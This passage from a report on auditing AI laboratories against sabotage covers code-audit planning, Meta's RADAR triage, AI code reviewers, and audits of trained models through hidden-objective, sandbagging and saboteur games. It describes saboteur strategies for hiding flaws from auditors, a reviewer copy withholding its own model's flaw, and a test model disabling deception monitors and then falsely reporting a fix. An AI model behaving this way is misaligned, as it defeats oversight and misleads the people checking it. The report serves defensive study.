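| Remove outside libraries that match their published releases | 560,000 | 2,800 |
| Remove programs that cannot affect the tests or their results | 150,000 | 750 |
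| Keep 30,000 privileged lines, and 10,000 others that tracing or the change history picked out | 40,000 | 200 |

The auditors use mutation testing and their judgement to pick out 1,000 of those 40,000 lines where one small change could falsify a result without setting off any other check. They read these lines at the Pvote pace. They also read a random sample of the lines they set aside.

| Work | Lines | Hours |
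|---|---|---|
| Drawing the map, comparing libraries, running the tools and sorting their warnings | | 400 |
| Slow reading, at 3 lines an hour | 1,000 | 333 |
| Ordinary reading, at 200 lines an hour | 39,000 | 195 |
| Random sample of everything else | 10,000 | 50 |
| Total | 50,000 | 978 |

Five people could do this in about six weeks. Reading the 1,000 most sensitive lines takes longer than reading the other 49,000, and preparation takes longer than either. A laboratory that asks a second question, such as whether anyone can switch off its monitoring, needs a new reading list but can reuse much of the map.

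If there is an 80 per cent chance that the flaw is on the reading list, and readers recognise such flaws 40 per cent of the time, the audit has about a 32 per cent chance of detecting it. If the same people had spent their 578 reading hours on randomly chosen lines, at the ordinary speed, they would have covered less than 12 per cent of the codebase and had under a 5 per cent chance of detecting the flaw. The advantage comes almost entirely from the 80 per cent figure, which is a guess about where whoever planted the flaw would have put it.

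### Risk scoring at Meta

Meta already uses automatic triage to decide which code changes people need to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, where a "diff" is a proposed change). In one year, the number of significant lines in the average change by a person grew by 105.9 per cent, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51 per cent. Together, these increases imply roughly three times as much code per developer. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

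RADAR sorts changes by who or what wrote them. An AI-written change can go live without human review only if it passes three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code that affects financial reporting.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in Meta's running services. Normally only the safest 20 per cent of changes qualify, or the safest 50 per cent for types of task with a good record.
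3. A language model reads the change. It must classify everything in it as safe, for example as the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Changes that fail any check go to a human reviewer. The rest wait for a set time so that a person can still reject them. The usual limit is stricter for code written by people, and only the safest 5 per cent of changes qualify.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the codebase. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents even without its review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

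The risk score is better evidence that triage works for ordinary mistakes. The paper gives the example of flagging 10 per cent of changes and catching 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. Someone who read only the flagged changes would see six times as many of these as someone who read a random 10 per cent.

The score may not find sabotage, because it predicts incidents, and a planted flaw that works as intended doesn't cause one, at least until someone triggers it. RADAR also gives more freedom to types of AI task that have gone 60 days without an incident, but a saboteur can build up a good record first, as Jia Tan did with XZ. A saboteur could also disguise a harmful change as one of the categories RADAR treats as safe, for example by removing a rarely used safety check and describing it as unused code.

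One of Meta's precautions would suit an AI laboratory well. RADAR does not automatically approve some AI tasks if their names contain words such as "test", so that AI systems don't alter the testing software without human review. But each organisation within Meta can set its own risk thresholds, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for changes written by software. Whoever controls such settings decides which changes people never read, so the settings of any triage system should be among the first things auditors read.

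### Hiding where the auditors do not look

Someone who works at the laboratory can guess much of the reading list and plant a flaw elsewhere. In the worked example, the random sample covers only about 1 per cent of the remaining lines. If a reader has a 40 per cent chance of recognising the flaw on reading it, the chance of detecting a flaw planted there is about 0.4 per cent.

This objection is weaker if the unread code is less dangerous. Suppose a flaw in the reward code would be worth 100 to the saboteur, and the worst flaw in an internal dashboard would be worth 10. If auditors catch 40 per cent of flaws in the reward code and never look at the dashboard, a flaw in the reward code is still worth 60 on average. Ignoring any penalty for being caught, the saboteur would prefer the dashboard only if auditors caught more than 90 per cent of flaws in the reward code. To avoid the auditors and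 still do serious damage, a saboteur therefore needs code that the auditors wrongly believe to be harmless.

Random checks are a good way to find such errors in the map. They can show whether unimportant-looking files can often do more than the auditors thought, though they are very unlikely to find a lone hidden flaw. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random checks are needed to find at least one failure. If 5 per cent of items fail, 45 checks have a 90 per cent chance of finding one, and 90 checks have a 99 per cent chance. An auditor could pick 90 files at random from the low-priority pile and establish what each can actually read, change and start. If none of them can do more than expected, then probably fewer than 5 per cent of the files in the pile can. In a large codebase, that could still be hundreds of files.

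Bodkin and colleagues worked out those numbers for a different check they propose, in which auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. The company would pause any release that depends on work nobody can explain. Auditors would choose some work at random and some because of warning signs, and would rotate between teams. The check is meant to catch a general loss of understanding. A saboteur might pass easily, because they understand the sabotaged code very well. Still, code that nobody can explain is an obvious candidate for the reading list.

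Auditors can also vary what they read. In the worked example, they could divide the 960,000 lines outside the list into 20 parts and read one part each quarter, chosen at random. This would add 240 hours a quarter. Over two years, readers would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding a given flaw in those lines, if they recognise it 40 per cent of the time when they read it and each reading is independent. The choice has to be unpredictable, because a saboteur who knew the schedule could remove the flaw before the reading and put it back afterwards.

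The strongest protection is to isolate low-priority code so that it cannot do the harm in question. The laboratory could run its dashboard on a separate machine, with a read-only copy of the test results and no secret keys. Even a malicious dashboard could not then alter the stored results or release a model. The auditors would have to read the permission settings and the program that copies the results, but these might come to a few hundred lines instead of the dashboard's tens of thousands. They would also have to find out how people use the dashboard, because it could still display a false score and mislead managers who rely on it to approve releases.

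## Using AI reviewers and checking their work

The laboratory in the worked example left 950,000 of its million lines of code unread. An AI reviewer can read those lines and reread them whenever they change. But if an AI system wrote much of the code, a similar system may not be the best choice to review it, so the laboratory also needs a way to check the reviewer's work.

### How an AI reviewer works

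OpenAI trained an early AI reviewer, CriticGPT, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared its criticism with that of contractors paid to review code. On code with errors that a model had made in normal use, people preferred CriticGPT's criticism in 63 per cent of cases, and it caught more bugs than the contractors did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But it sometimes described bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

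CriticGPT dealt with fairly simple tasks. A current reviewer is an agent with a copy of the whole repository, instructions about what to report, and a machine on which it can run code. For each pull request, it typically does the following:

1. It reads the change and works out what the author was trying to do.
2. It searches the repository for code that uses the changed functions, and for the settings and tests that affect them.
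3. It picks out ways in which the change could fail.
4. It writes a small test for each possible failure and runs it.
5. It drops the suspicions that it cannot support and reports the rest, with the file, the line and an explanation.

The second step is impossible for a reviewer that sees only the changed lines. Suppose a function returns the share of a model's answers that are dangerous, and a pull request makes it return 0.08 instead of 8 for 8 per cent. The new code is correct, but a program in another folder blocks the release of any model that scores above 5. Scores can no longer exceed 1, so the program will never block a model. A reviewer with the whole repository can search for every use of the function, find the release program, run it with a score of 0.08 and see that it lets the model through.

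Trębacz and colleagues found with GPT-5 that access to the repository also prevents false alarms. A reviewer that sees only the change may warn that a value could be missing, even when another file already checks for that.

### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to comment only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. They calculate the value of a comment as

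P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

C(saved) is the cost the developer avoids by fixing the problem. C(human verification) is the cost of checking the comment, and C(false alarm) is the damage a wrong comment does, for instance by making the developer trust the reviewer less.

Suppose a comment takes half an hour to check, and a false alarm does further damage equivalent to half an hour of work. If the suspected bug would take ten hours to clean up later, the comment is worth making when it has at least about a 10 per cent chance of being right. If the bug would take one hour, the chance has to be at least 67 per cent, and if it would take only half an hour, the bug is not worth mentioning.

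OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. That tradeoff is sensible for everyday mistakes but wrong for sabotage. If a backdoor in the release program would do damage equivalent to 10,000 hours of work, the same formula justifies a comment with a one in 10,000 chance of being right. Auditors could never check 10,000 such comments, but they could start with those most likely to be right, if the reviewer lists the less likely ones instead of dropping them.

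Users can change this balance by telling the reviewer to report either everything it finds or only the most serious and certain problems. OpenAI uses a more sensitive setting when it trains coding models, because no developer has to read the extra false alarms. A laboratory could similarly use a strict setting for developers and a much more sensitive one for auditors examining privileged code.

A project can also keep standing instructions for the reviewer in a file in its repository. Anyone who can edit that file can tell the reviewer what to ignore, so human auditors should read the file and its change history before they rely on the reviewer's results.

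### What OpenAI measured

By October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was examining more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request in the company's internal repositories. It commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of its comments on pull requests written by people.

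These figures show how often developers acted on comments. They do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewer missed. Some of the comments that developers ignored were also correct. In a talk about the project, Trębacz described being sure that some of the reviewer's comments were wrong, and realising only after an hour of close study that they were right.

OpenAI concluded from the two percentages that the reviewer was similarly effective on AI-written and human-written code. That may be true, but the seven-point gap is hard to interpret. Codex may make fewer mistakes worth fixing, the people who use it may know the code less well and find comments harder to judge, or the reviewer may be missing Codex's worst mistakes and commenting on trivial ones.

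A controlled experiment by Trębacz and colleagues was less reassuring. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many the current reviewer found with different amounts of computing. It found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computing that the coding agent had used, and extra computing mostly reduced false alarms. But it consistently found a smaller share of the problems in AI-written code, and its detection rate there fell faster as computing was reduced. Cutting the reviewer's computing would therefore weaken detection most in the kind of code that is growing fastest. The experiment could not include flaws that the earlier reviewer had missed, and well-hidden sabotage would be among them.

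### What AI has found in large codebases

In 2026 AI systems found serious flaws in old, heavily tested software on a far larger scale than human auditors ever had. In April Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search for vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

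The most detailed published account of such a search comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be practical. Its current system lets agents run code. Each agent gets one file, is told in effect that there is a bug in that part of the code, and has to produce a test that triggers the bug. The system drops any suspected bug that the agent cannot reproduce. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and pass the rest to engineers. People also help choose which files the agents examine.

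This system, using Mythos Preview, found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One bug the models found was 20 years old. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, because every bug still needed a careful repair.

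Anthropic also searched open-source software itself and sent many of the results to outside security firms for checking. The disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Sent to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
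| Sent without a check by an outside firm (part of the 5,087) | 3,225 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they checked, but they prioritised the most serious ones, so this rate may not hold for the 31,590 they had not reached. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

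Results were much worse at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports on 34 findings that Anthropic sent to the project. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had assessed 25 of them. He rejected 19 (76 per cent) as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. VulnCheck attributes the burden on maintainers to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a service that sends them reports no person has reviewed. The curl code may also contain fewer serious flaws than most, which would raise the share of false alarms.

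Human review is now the limiting factor. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), dated 8 October, reports that the company had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Less than four weeks later, it had about 9,000 more to review and had got through only a few hundred. According to the security company VulnCheck, the public record of Anthropic's findings had 1,670 entries marked as duplicates in November, up from two in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes VulnCheck's complaint that the work of sorting findings is moving to volunteers.

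An audit team could easily end up in the same position. If an AI reviewer produced 1,000 findings for the laboratory in the worked example, and each took an hour to check, the checking alone would take longer than the whole 978-hour audit.

### Accidental vulnerabilities and planted flaws

Most of the vulnerabilities on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved for its data. AI agents are well suited to finding these errors because standard tools automatically report when a test triggers one. An agent can therefore try thousands of inputs without a person judging the results.

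A planted flaw may not break any general rule. The scoring program that skips slow answers never crashes and uses memory correctly. An agent could easily write a test showing that it skips them, but would first have to work out that a safety score should include them. Working that out requires knowing what the program is for, which may not be documented in the repository.

A search for accidental vulnerabilities would still catch some sabotage. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in the chat software Rocket.Chat that let outsiders bypass the login and gain administrator permissions. If somebody had planted it, the same search would have found it. But the number of accidental flaws a reviewer finds is weak evidence of how often it would catch planted ones, as was true of the human experts who examined California's voting machines.

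*BinaryAudit*, a set of tests from the software company Quesma, measures how often AI agents find backdoors in programs without source code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The testers planted backdoors in copies of open-source network software and gave AI agents the compiled binaries. In most tasks an agent passed only if it identified the function that contained the backdoor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49 per cent of the tasks. On clean programs, the models raised false alarms 28 per cent of the time. The backdoors were not particularly sophisticated, and the testers thought a skilled person could have found them fairly easily.

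In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but assumed this was a normal feature of the program and never checked where the commands came from. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and reported a backdoor in code that did not exist. A person could have disproved that report in a minute by running the program with the option it described.

Later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* include detection and false-alarm rates for two stronger systems. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46 per cent of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 per cent and flagged 17 per cent of clean programs. If the prior probability of a backdoor is 10 per cent, and every failure to find one counts as a clean report, a clean report from Codex lowers the probability to 5.7 per cent and one from Gemini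 lowers it to 6.4 per cent. A clean report from Codex is therefore slightly stronger evidence that a program has no backdoor, even though Codex found fewer backdoors.

A flag from Gemini would raise the probability only to 24 per cent. A flag from Codex looks almost conclusive, but the collection has only 33 tasks, and many are not clean programs. If a system raised no false alarms on ten clean programs, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

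The amount of computing used greatly affected the detection rate. GPT-5.2 Codex found only 9 per cent of the backdoors at its ordinary setting, a fifth of what it found at its highest. Readers can therefore infer very little about an AI reviewer's detection rate from an audit report that names the reviewer but omits its settings.

Newer models would probably do better, since Quesma's results include no models from the GPT-6 generation and AI has become much better at analysing binaries. The AI reviewer's task is also easier when auditors have the source code. But someone planting a flaw in an AI laboratory's code would presumably try harder to hide it than Quesma did.

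### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so the reviewer may overlook the same kinds of flaws as the writer. Suppose the model misses 20 per cent of flaws in a general test. When it writes code, it corrects many of the flaws it notices, so the remaining flaws are largely of the kinds it overlooks. A second copy reviewing that code might miss more than half of them, rather than 20 per cent.

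The two copies may also share an aim. If a coding model deliberately planted a flaw, a copy reviewing the code might recognise the flaw and leave it out of its report. The copies would not need to communicate, because the same weights could lead both to the same choice. Giving the reviewer more computing power would not help, since it would already have found the flaw.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether a model learns to evade its own checks, so they rely on comparing how often developers act on the reviewer's comments about AI-written and human-written code. That comparison might reveal a model that regularly let its own mistakes through, but the percentages would not visibly change if the model withheld comments on one pull request in 10,000.

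Using another developer's model makes a shared aim less likely, and it may also reduce shared blind spots. Firefox offers some evidence. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the browser after Mozilla had spent months searching it with Claude and other models. The earlier searches were therefore incomplete, but the difference between developers is only one possible explanation, because GPT-6 Cyber is newer than Mythos Preview and Firefox's code had changed in the meantime.

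Different models also miss some of the same things, as in the earlier comparison of five AI reviewers, probably because their developers train them on much of the same public code. An AI company may refuse to send its most secret code to a competitor for review, but it could run a model with published weights on its own machines instead.

### Checking the reviewer

An examiner can measure how much the choice of reviewer matters by planting flaws in the code. The company's coding model, another developer's model and a skilled programmer could each plant 50 flaws in separate copies. If the reviewer found 80 per cent of the flaws from the other two sources but 50 per cent of those from the company's model, the company would know that it needed a different reviewer for that model's code.

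As with human auditors, the examiner should put the seeded flaws into routine work. Otherwise, a reviewer protecting its own model's sabotage could report everything in an obvious test and nothing the rest of the time. The examiner can also publish a hash of the list of flaws before the review begins. Anthropic publishes hashes of its vulnerability findings so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody altered the details. This partly answers the complaint in Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking people to trust claims without the details. In an audit, the hash would stop the examiner from later removing from the list any flaws the reviewer missed.

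Auditors do not have to trust an AI reviewer's finding if they can reproduce it themselves. If the reviewer reports that the grading program skips slow answers, it can include a test with ten answers, three of them slow, in which the program counts only seven. An auditor can read that test in a few minutes and run it on a separate machine. The result does not depend on whether the reviewer is honest or was made by the same company as the coding model.

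A reviewer can prove that a flaw exists by triggering it, but a report that finds no flaws can't come with such a test, and it is evidence only if the reviewer actually looked. The auditors could ask for a log of the files it opened, the failures it considered and the tests it ran. In such logs, Mozilla's engineers saw agents repeatedly try one way out of Firefox's sandbox and fail because of a change Mozilla had made in response to earlier reports. Logs can also show that a reviewer skipped a file or gave up early. They are less useful if the reviewer is hiding something, since it could run plenty of tests and avoid the one that would reveal the flaw.

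People can also read a random sample of the changes that the AI reviewer passed. Suppose they read 300 of them, would recognise half of any flaws present, and find none. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this rules out a flaw rate above about 2 per cent among the passed changes. The company with 802 developers handles about 35,000 pull requests a month, and 2 per cent of those is 700. So the sample could show that the reviewer is not failing badly, but it would almost certainly miss a single planted flaw.

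The most useful of these checks against sabotage by the coding model itself are probably using an AI reviewer from another developer and planting known flaws in the code, because both address problems the reviewer fails to report. Evidence that can be rerun is still worth requiring for every finding, mainly because it saves so much human time.

### Relying too much on a clean review

Trębacz said in the talk that people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer to verify their code. OpenAI monitors how many problems get past review, and reports that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes. This is encouraging evidence that the reviewer catches ordinary bugs, but not that it would catch hidden non-cooperative behaviour.

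An AI reviewer can make an audit worse if people read less carefully because of it. Suppose a person working alone finds 40 per cent of all flaws, and an AI reviewer finds 60 per cent of ordinary bugs but no planted flaws. If the two work independently, together they find 76 per cent of the ordinary bugs. But if the person relaxes after seeing a clean AI review and finds only 10 per cent of flaws, the share of planted flaws found falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent.

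| | Ordinary bugs found | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40% | 40% |
| Person and AI, with the person still reading carefully | 76% | 40% |
| Person and AI, with the person reassured by the AI | 64% | 10% |

The company would see its detection rate for ordinary bugs rise from 40 to 64 per cent and conclude that review had improved, even though its detection rate for planted flaws had fallen by three quarters.

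The simplest precaution is to have people write down their own findings on the most privileged code before they see the AI's. Examiners can also plant flaws that they know the AI reviewer misses, and measure whether people still find them. If people don't, their sign-off adds no assurance about that kind of flaw. Companies should also avoid labelling a change "safe" just because the reviewer found no problem. A label such as "no problem found in 12 minutes, with 40 files read" would be more accurate, though less reassuring.

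### What people still have to judge

With good AI reviewers, auditors spend less time searching and more time deciding what the findings mean. Many of these decisions depend on facts outside the code. If a reviewer shows that a spam filter exempts government accounts, someone still has to find out who agreed to the exemption and whether the company disclosed it. If a reviewer shows that a safety test skips slow answers, the auditors have to ask the people who wrote the test why, and compare their explanation with the change history.

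People also have to decide how serious each finding is. Security ratings are designed for attacks by outsiders and may badly underrate sabotage inside a laboratory. Mozilla, for example, gives its high rating to memory errors that an ordinary visit to a web page could trigger. A scoring program that inflates a model's results gives outsiders no access, so by that standard it might count as a minor bug or not as a security problem at all. Counting findings can't replace this judgement. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that the number of published vulnerabilities doesn't reliably measure a product's security, partly because companies do not have to publish the ones they find themselves.

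Trębacz said that experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to tell whether a single comment was correct when they did not maintain the code themselves. Outside auditors have the same disadvantage, and the people who could help them most are the developers whose work they are examining. For a finding in the reward or monitoring code, it is worth paying a second engineer who did not help write that section to learn it properly before anyone accepts the developers' explanation.

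## Auditing the trained model

Auditors who have read all the important code still have to examine the model itself, because the reward code does not show what the model learned. A model that tries to be accurate can earn the same scores in training as one that tells its grader what the grader likes to hear. The two models behave differently only where the grader makes mistakes or nobody is grading.

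Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to give answers that reward models would score highly. A reward model is an AI system that imitates human ratings to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that reward models make these mistakes, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, and new ones that it learned about only during testing.

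An auditor could have read the training software and every example of the 47 habits without predicting the other five, because that required working out what the habits had in common. The model's responses readily revealed its goal of getting high scores, so the researchers also trained it to hide that goal.

### Searching the training data

An auditor needs a copy of the training data to search it. The auditor enters a phrase and gets back a list of passages. A keyword search finds passages that contain the exact words. A semantic search ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the phrase, so a search for "car repairs" can also find a text about mending a van.

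Auditors used semantic search on the training data of Anthropic's model to look for text about AI models with concerning behaviours, and found the documents about reward models' mistakes. But if an auditor had noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe and searched for similar text, the search would have returned only more recipes, so the auditor needs some idea of the cause before the search can find it.

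This method also works only if the developer hands over the data and the fault has a recognisable source in it. Anthropic cautions that a real model's faults may not come from one small, revealing set of documents.

### Probing behaviour

In a behavioural test, the auditor gives the model prompts and studies the transcripts. The simplest method is to chat with the model. Anthropic's model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, said the chocolate added depth of flavour.

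Auditors with more control can also write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue, which researchers call prefilling. When an auditor began an answer with what looked like private notes about things not to mention, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Auditors can also have the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model had been trained to keep its secret when writing as the assistant, but the user messages it wrote sometimes included questions about what it had been trained to conceal.

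Behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers try. If a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, a test with 2,000 random requests has about a 2 per cent chance of including such a request. A backdoor's trigger is even less likely to come up by chance, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found with any feasible number of queries. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

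### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each step. An auditor who has the weights can record these activations, but a single activation rarely corresponds to a single idea. The same one might be high for legal documents, the colour green and questions in Portuguese.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates these numbers into something easier to read. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and describes each set of activations *x* as a combination of a few of them:

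x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature's pattern and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes almost all the *f* values to zero while keeping the sum close to *x*. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, each tends to stand for something recognisable. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

The auditor enters a prompt and gets a list of the features that were active at each word. When Anthropic's model wrote a recipe with chocolate, the list included features for cooking and for reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched the features for reward models' mistakes on and off and showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. A semantic search starting from the recipe could not have found that connection.

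The lists of features can be long and full of irrelevant entries, and their meanings are researchers' interpretations. Successes are also easy to overrate. One search through the features seemed to extract a secret from the model, but the researchers then found that an ordinary semantic search with the same phrase worked equally well.

A probe is a simpler tool, a formula that turns activations into a single score, for example for deception. Researchers fit it to examples of honest and deceptive text. It may pick up some other difference between the examples, and then it gives the wrong answer on a new model.

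### The first blind auditing game

In an auditing game, auditors examine models, some or all of which have a hidden behaviour, without being told the answer. The first blind game used the model with the 52 habits. The researchers who trained it kept the details from four teams of colleagues, who had different levels of access to the model and its data.

After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the habits. Each team had to explain what caused that habit and list the model's other habits with the same cause. Three of the four teams correctly attributed the habit to the reward models' mistakes and identified all 52 habits.

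Three of the four teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the mistakes. They could then read the full list of mistakes or ask the model what it knew about the subject. The best team needed only one researcher, who worked for 90 minutes and found the documents with a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

Anthropic advises against strong conclusions about which approach is best, because only four teams took part. The game also could not measure false alarms, because there was only one model and the teams knew something was wrong with it.

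### A game the auditors lost

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors did worse than chance. One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were innocent. The team also gave models distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

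The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes. They judged one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, but they also flagged the three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

Reading transcripts failed because the other team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like those of a model that couldn't do any better. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them.

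Training worked best. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagger returned to full performance on that test. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging, but a laboratory does not need that proof if it only wants to know how capable its model is. Taylor and colleagues recommend giving models this kind of training before relying on their test scores. They caution that it may not work as well on a model that underperforms for its own reasons, without a password.

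### Three saboteurs that did not hide

In January 2026 Anthropic tested whether the audit it runs before releasing a model would catch one that was openly sabotaging the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic, three of which were saboteurs.

The researchers made each saboteur by instructing a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and collecting its responses. They then removed the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained another copy of the model on what was left. None of the saboteurs was trained to evade an audit.

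| Model | Additional training | Did the auditing agent expose it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Benign 1 | None beyond the internal knowledge | |
| Benign 2 | Documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave | |
| Saboteur 1 | Subtle sabotage of coding tasks and of answers to questions | No |
| Saboteur 2 | Subtle sabotage of coding tasks, and documents giving a motive for it | No |
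| Saboteur 3 | Blatant sabotage of coding tasks | Yes |

An auditing agent is an AI system that probes another model and reports what it finds. Anthropic used its own version of an agent called Petri, which invents a situation, plays the user and the computer system, and scores the model's behaviour. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits.

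Bowman judged all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. Some of the evidence was blatant. In one transcript, a model had to repair a monitoring program that kept running out of memory. It made the functions that load the patterns for detecting deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem. Another model wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that the situation might be a test.

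The agent's summary and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and it had nearly always described and scored those transcripts correctly. But that evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report.

A few high-scoring transcripts barely change the average of a large set. If 10 out of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. The benign models in this game also behaved erratically, so a difference that small would not have stood out. The written summary left out the incriminating transcripts. Bowman found them by sorting the transcripts and reading those with the highest scores, including scores for "bizarre" behaviour.

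An audit report should therefore give the worst cases as well as the averages, and a person should read those cases. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the agent would have done better if the benign models had been as well behaved as the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases, because the scores alone would then have exposed all three saboteurs.

The game provides much less evidence about saboteurs that conceal themselves. If a model did only slightly worse work than it could, each transcript would look like an honest mistake. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this effectively. Prefilling and reading the private reasoning might also fail on a model that did not learn its behaviour from written instructions or documents. A model that recognised the audit could also behave well until it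 was over.

### Auditing agents on their own

People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that an AI investigator solved the game with the 52 habits in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When another system combined the findings of many such agents, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts would have about the same chance of at least one success, so running many agents helped less than one might hope.

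Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They report that models taught from documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of the test prompts before the training against confession, and about 2 per cent after the more effective version of it.

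An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. The results below are averages over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Giving the model plain text to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
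| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper made the difference because the investigator did not use the tools well by itself. In two thirds of the runs where it could have given the model plain text to continue, it never did. When prefilling, it often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

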